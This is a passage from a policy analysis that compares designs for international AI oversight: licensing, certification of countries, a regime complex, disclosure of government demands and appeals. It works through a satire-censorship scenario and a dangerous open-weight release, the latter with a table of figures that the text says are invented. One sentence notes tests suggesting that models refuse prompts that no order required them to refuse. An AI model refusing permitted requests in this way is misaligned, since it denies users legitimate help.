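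Governments could gradually ask for more information. Trager and colleagues would require data centres to report frontier training and access to frontier models for "high-risk uses". A data centre can detect much of the training from its hardware, but to identify high-risk uses it needs to know what the customer is doing. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include Google, Meta and civil society organisations, warns in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* that tracing chips could also harm privacy if it made people's devices trackable or gave hackers a way in. Tracing only the chips in large data centres would avoid most of that danger.

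### Making demands public

Several governments already press companies to change a model's answers without passing a law. A treaty could require each member to publish every demand about outputs, with its date, legal basis and effect. The Global Network Initiative wants companies to keep records of such demands, disclose them where feasible, and notify affected users where local law allows. Journalists and courts could then challenge a demand, and researchers could check whether refusals increased after it.

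Disclosure does little to weaken oversight if officials can delay publishing details that would help an attacker. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) publishes the results of its safety audits but shares security audits only among its member states, as Klein and Patrick note. A similar rule could let officials withhold the details of a software weakness while still requiring them to disclose ministers' requests to remove content such as jokes.

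The exception for national security is the weak point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security, partly because governments often regulate AI in those areas through unpublished instruments. Outsiders cannot tell whether an instrument is secret or does not exist, and an empty public register would leave the same doubt. Companies could at least report how many secret demands they had received. American law already lets them do this in broad ranges for some national-security requests. Informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister, might still leave no record.

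### Appeals and time limits

An independent court or panel could hear complaints that the body had exceeded its mandate or that a member had misused its standards. The Global Network Initiative wants independent judges to decide whether content is illegal, instead of leaving companies to guess. This protects expression, as well as small developers who cannot lobby a regulator. But a hearing before every safety order would cause dangerous delays, so a regulator could act first in an emergency and face review within days.

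A right of appeal is of little use if the case is never heard, and RUSI found that people whose accounts a government had frozen sometimes could not get a response or a hearing date from a court. *Mitigating the unintended consequences of the FATF Standards*, by MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe body that evaluates countries' controls on money laundering, explains that a 2025 FATF procedure lets countries, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank raise concerns about the treatment of non-profits. A persecuted group therefore generally needs one of them to take up its case. Groups can also send evidence for a country's regular evaluation, but MONEYVAL passes it to the government concerned and identifies the source.

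RUSI suggests learning from the ombudsperson who reviews requests to leave a UN terrorism sanctions list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee wants to keep it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. A similar rule for AI would stop one government from blocking an appeal, though powerful members could still try to influence who sat on the appeals panel.

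Time limits put the burden of proof on the regulator. Proposals for joint projects and central institutions already include expiry dates for the whole arrangement, but individual orders could expire too. An order to suspend a hosted model might expire after 30 days unless the regulator produced new evidence. RUSI wants time limits on asset freezes for the same reason. It also found that some banks kept accounts frozen after an order had lapsed, because they feared a penalty. An AI company might likewise keep a filter it no longer needed, so the law would have to protect companies that removed one.

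Expiry works badly for a decision to withhold open weights. A hosted model that returns after 30 days can go offline again if a danger appears, but nobody can undo the release of weights. A hold on weights might therefore need a longer limit, with a stricter independent review each time the regulator renewed it. Without that review, regulators could renew the hold out of habit until it became a permanent ban.

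### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would leave each government to regulate its own companies. It would certify a country only after checking that the country's laws met agreed minimum standards for civilian AI and that its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling advanced chips to those countries.

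Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish another country because each would prefer that others bear the cost. If a state lost its own certificate for continuing to trade with the offender, states would punish violations by default. The arrangement could still collapse if a large market left and others followed. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few states could start it. Poorer members could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them and leave any penalties to their own courts.

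Certification would let each country keep its own speech laws. But a government could earn a cybersecurity certificate while censoring every chatbot at home, unless members counted misuse of the rules as non-compliance. The Royal United Services Institute recommends that the Financial Action Task Force count misuse of its rules this way when it evaluates countries.

Certification leaves less room for open weights than its local control suggests. In the licensing system that Trager and colleagues sketch, regulators would require developers above the threshold to prevent prohibited fine-tuning and unauthorised copying of weights. A developer that publishes its weights cannot prevent either. The system could therefore allow small open models while blocking the release of large ones, unless states wrote a separate rule for open models. Import bans would also work poorly on weights that anyone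 can download, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

The greatest practical difficulty is that the United States might refuse to join. Its trading partners would then have to either ban products containing American AI or make an exception that removed much of the threat of a ban.

### Several bodies with separate tasks

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, an American think tank, argues against one global agency with a broad remit. His case has three main parts:

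- Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI raise different problems, which need different experts and rules.
- UN members disagree even on narrow questions. When the General Assembly considered its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which was not binding, five countries voted against it and eight abstained.
- Governments broadly agree on why nuclear proliferation is dangerous, but experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI.

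Nabil would have existing UN agencies work on AI within their own fields. They could develop voluntary standards and advise countries that lack expertise, and the ITU could do more on technical standards. Developers could still ignore the voluntary standards. Nabil's argument is strong against an agency that covers everything from hiring software to weapons, but much weaker against one that covers only a short list of AI capabilities, especially now that AI agents have broken into real organisations. He also accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

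Klein and Patrick expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. They identify four tasks: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security. Different groups of countries could handle each task, sometimes with companies and civil society as full members. For example, the World Health Organization could write standards for medical AI, and a smaller group of allies could agree on stricter safety tests.

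If oversight were divided among several institutions, no single body would hold enough power to decide what every model may say, and a failure in one would not destroy the others. Existing agencies could also start work before governments had negotiated a treaty. But some dangers might not be covered by any institution, and several bodies might ask a small developer for slightly different versions of the same report. A government that disliked one body's answer could try another, a practice called forum shopping. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning that rivalry between major powers can badly fragment such a system.

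Bad rules can also spread between separate bodies. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted FATF's standards. Klein and Patrick treat this as a success, but the two bodies' acceptance also gave more force to standards that some governments were misusing.

### A government asks for protection from criticism

Suppose a member state complains that chatbots are helping citizens write satire about its president. It calls this a threat to public order and asks for an international viewpoint rule that classes such criticism as a security risk.

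With a single licensing agency, the board would decide whether to grant the government's request. If it agreed, every developer that needed a licence would have to train its model to refuse such prompts, or add a filter, even for users in countries where mocking a president is legal. Users could remove the refusal from an open-weight model, so the agency might deny it a licence, though copies already in circulation would keep working. A closed list would require the agency's staff to reject the government's request at once, and a developer could appeal if they did not. The government might then ask the board to list "automated political destabilisation" as a dangerous capability, and users' and developers' freedom would depend on how the board and the review panel interpreted that phrase.

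Under certification, the government could pass its own law without anyone's approval. A foreign developer would have to filter answers in that country or leave its market, but would not have to change the model elsewhere. Local companies might have to stop hosting an open model, but people abroad could keep using it. The government could also propose its rule as a common standard. Trager and colleagues would sometimes let the organisation consider a standard without seeing the technical explanation for it, so that states don't have to reveal secrets. That makes sense when the explanation would expose a weakness in a power grid, but it would also let this government claim to have secret evidence that satire causes riots. The organisation could prevent this by refusing secret evidence for any rule about outputs.

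In a regime complex, a network of safety institutes could refuse the request, and the government might then persuade a regional organisation to adopt a sentence about "social stability". Developers would have to comply only if a country with power over them made that sentence law. The open-weight model would stay available almost everywhere. This design best protects users outside the country, though local critics would still face their own police. The Oversight Board's tests suggest that models might also refuse prompts without any order to do so.

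### A dangerous model is about to become public

Suppose a company plans to publish a large model's weights in 14 days, and an outside tester finds that the model can cheaply turn new software patches into working attacks. The invented figures below show how many days each design might need to respond.

| Design | Confirm the finding | Decide what to do | Carry it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
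| Single licensing agency | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Certification, willing home government | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Certification, reluctant home government | 4 | 90 | 30 | 124 |
| Regime complex | 10 | 30 | 5 | 45 |

The agency could refuse a licence and tell the developer to keep the weights private until it had fixed the problem. Under certification, the company's own government would make that decision. If the government refused to act, the organisation would have to investigate, withdraw the country's certificate and wait for other members to restrict trade. By then the model would have been public for months, and an import ban would not stop criminals who had downloaded it from using it.

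The regime complex would be 31 days late. One body would repeat the test, another would discuss whether the result crossed a threshold, and governments would then have to act under their own laws. The absence of a central authority, which protected satire in the first case, would here delay an order that most governments might support. The agency would be fast only if the developer's country obeyed it, which is uncertain for the many open models made in China.

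Once the weights were public, the most urgent task would be to warn software makers and hospitals. A regime complex could do that quickly if one of its bodies already shared incident reports, because issuing a warning would not require a vote.

Members of a regime complex could decide faster by agreeing in advance that a failed test for a named cyber capability triggers a temporary hold under each country's law. That would remove the 30 days of discussion in the example, but confirming the finding and carrying out the hold would still take 15 days, one day too long. The rule would also have to require perhaps 30 days' notice before anyone published the weights of a large model. Developers of harmless models would have to wait too, and a small group that made an existing open model more dangerous with a little extra training could still fall below the threshold and give no notice.
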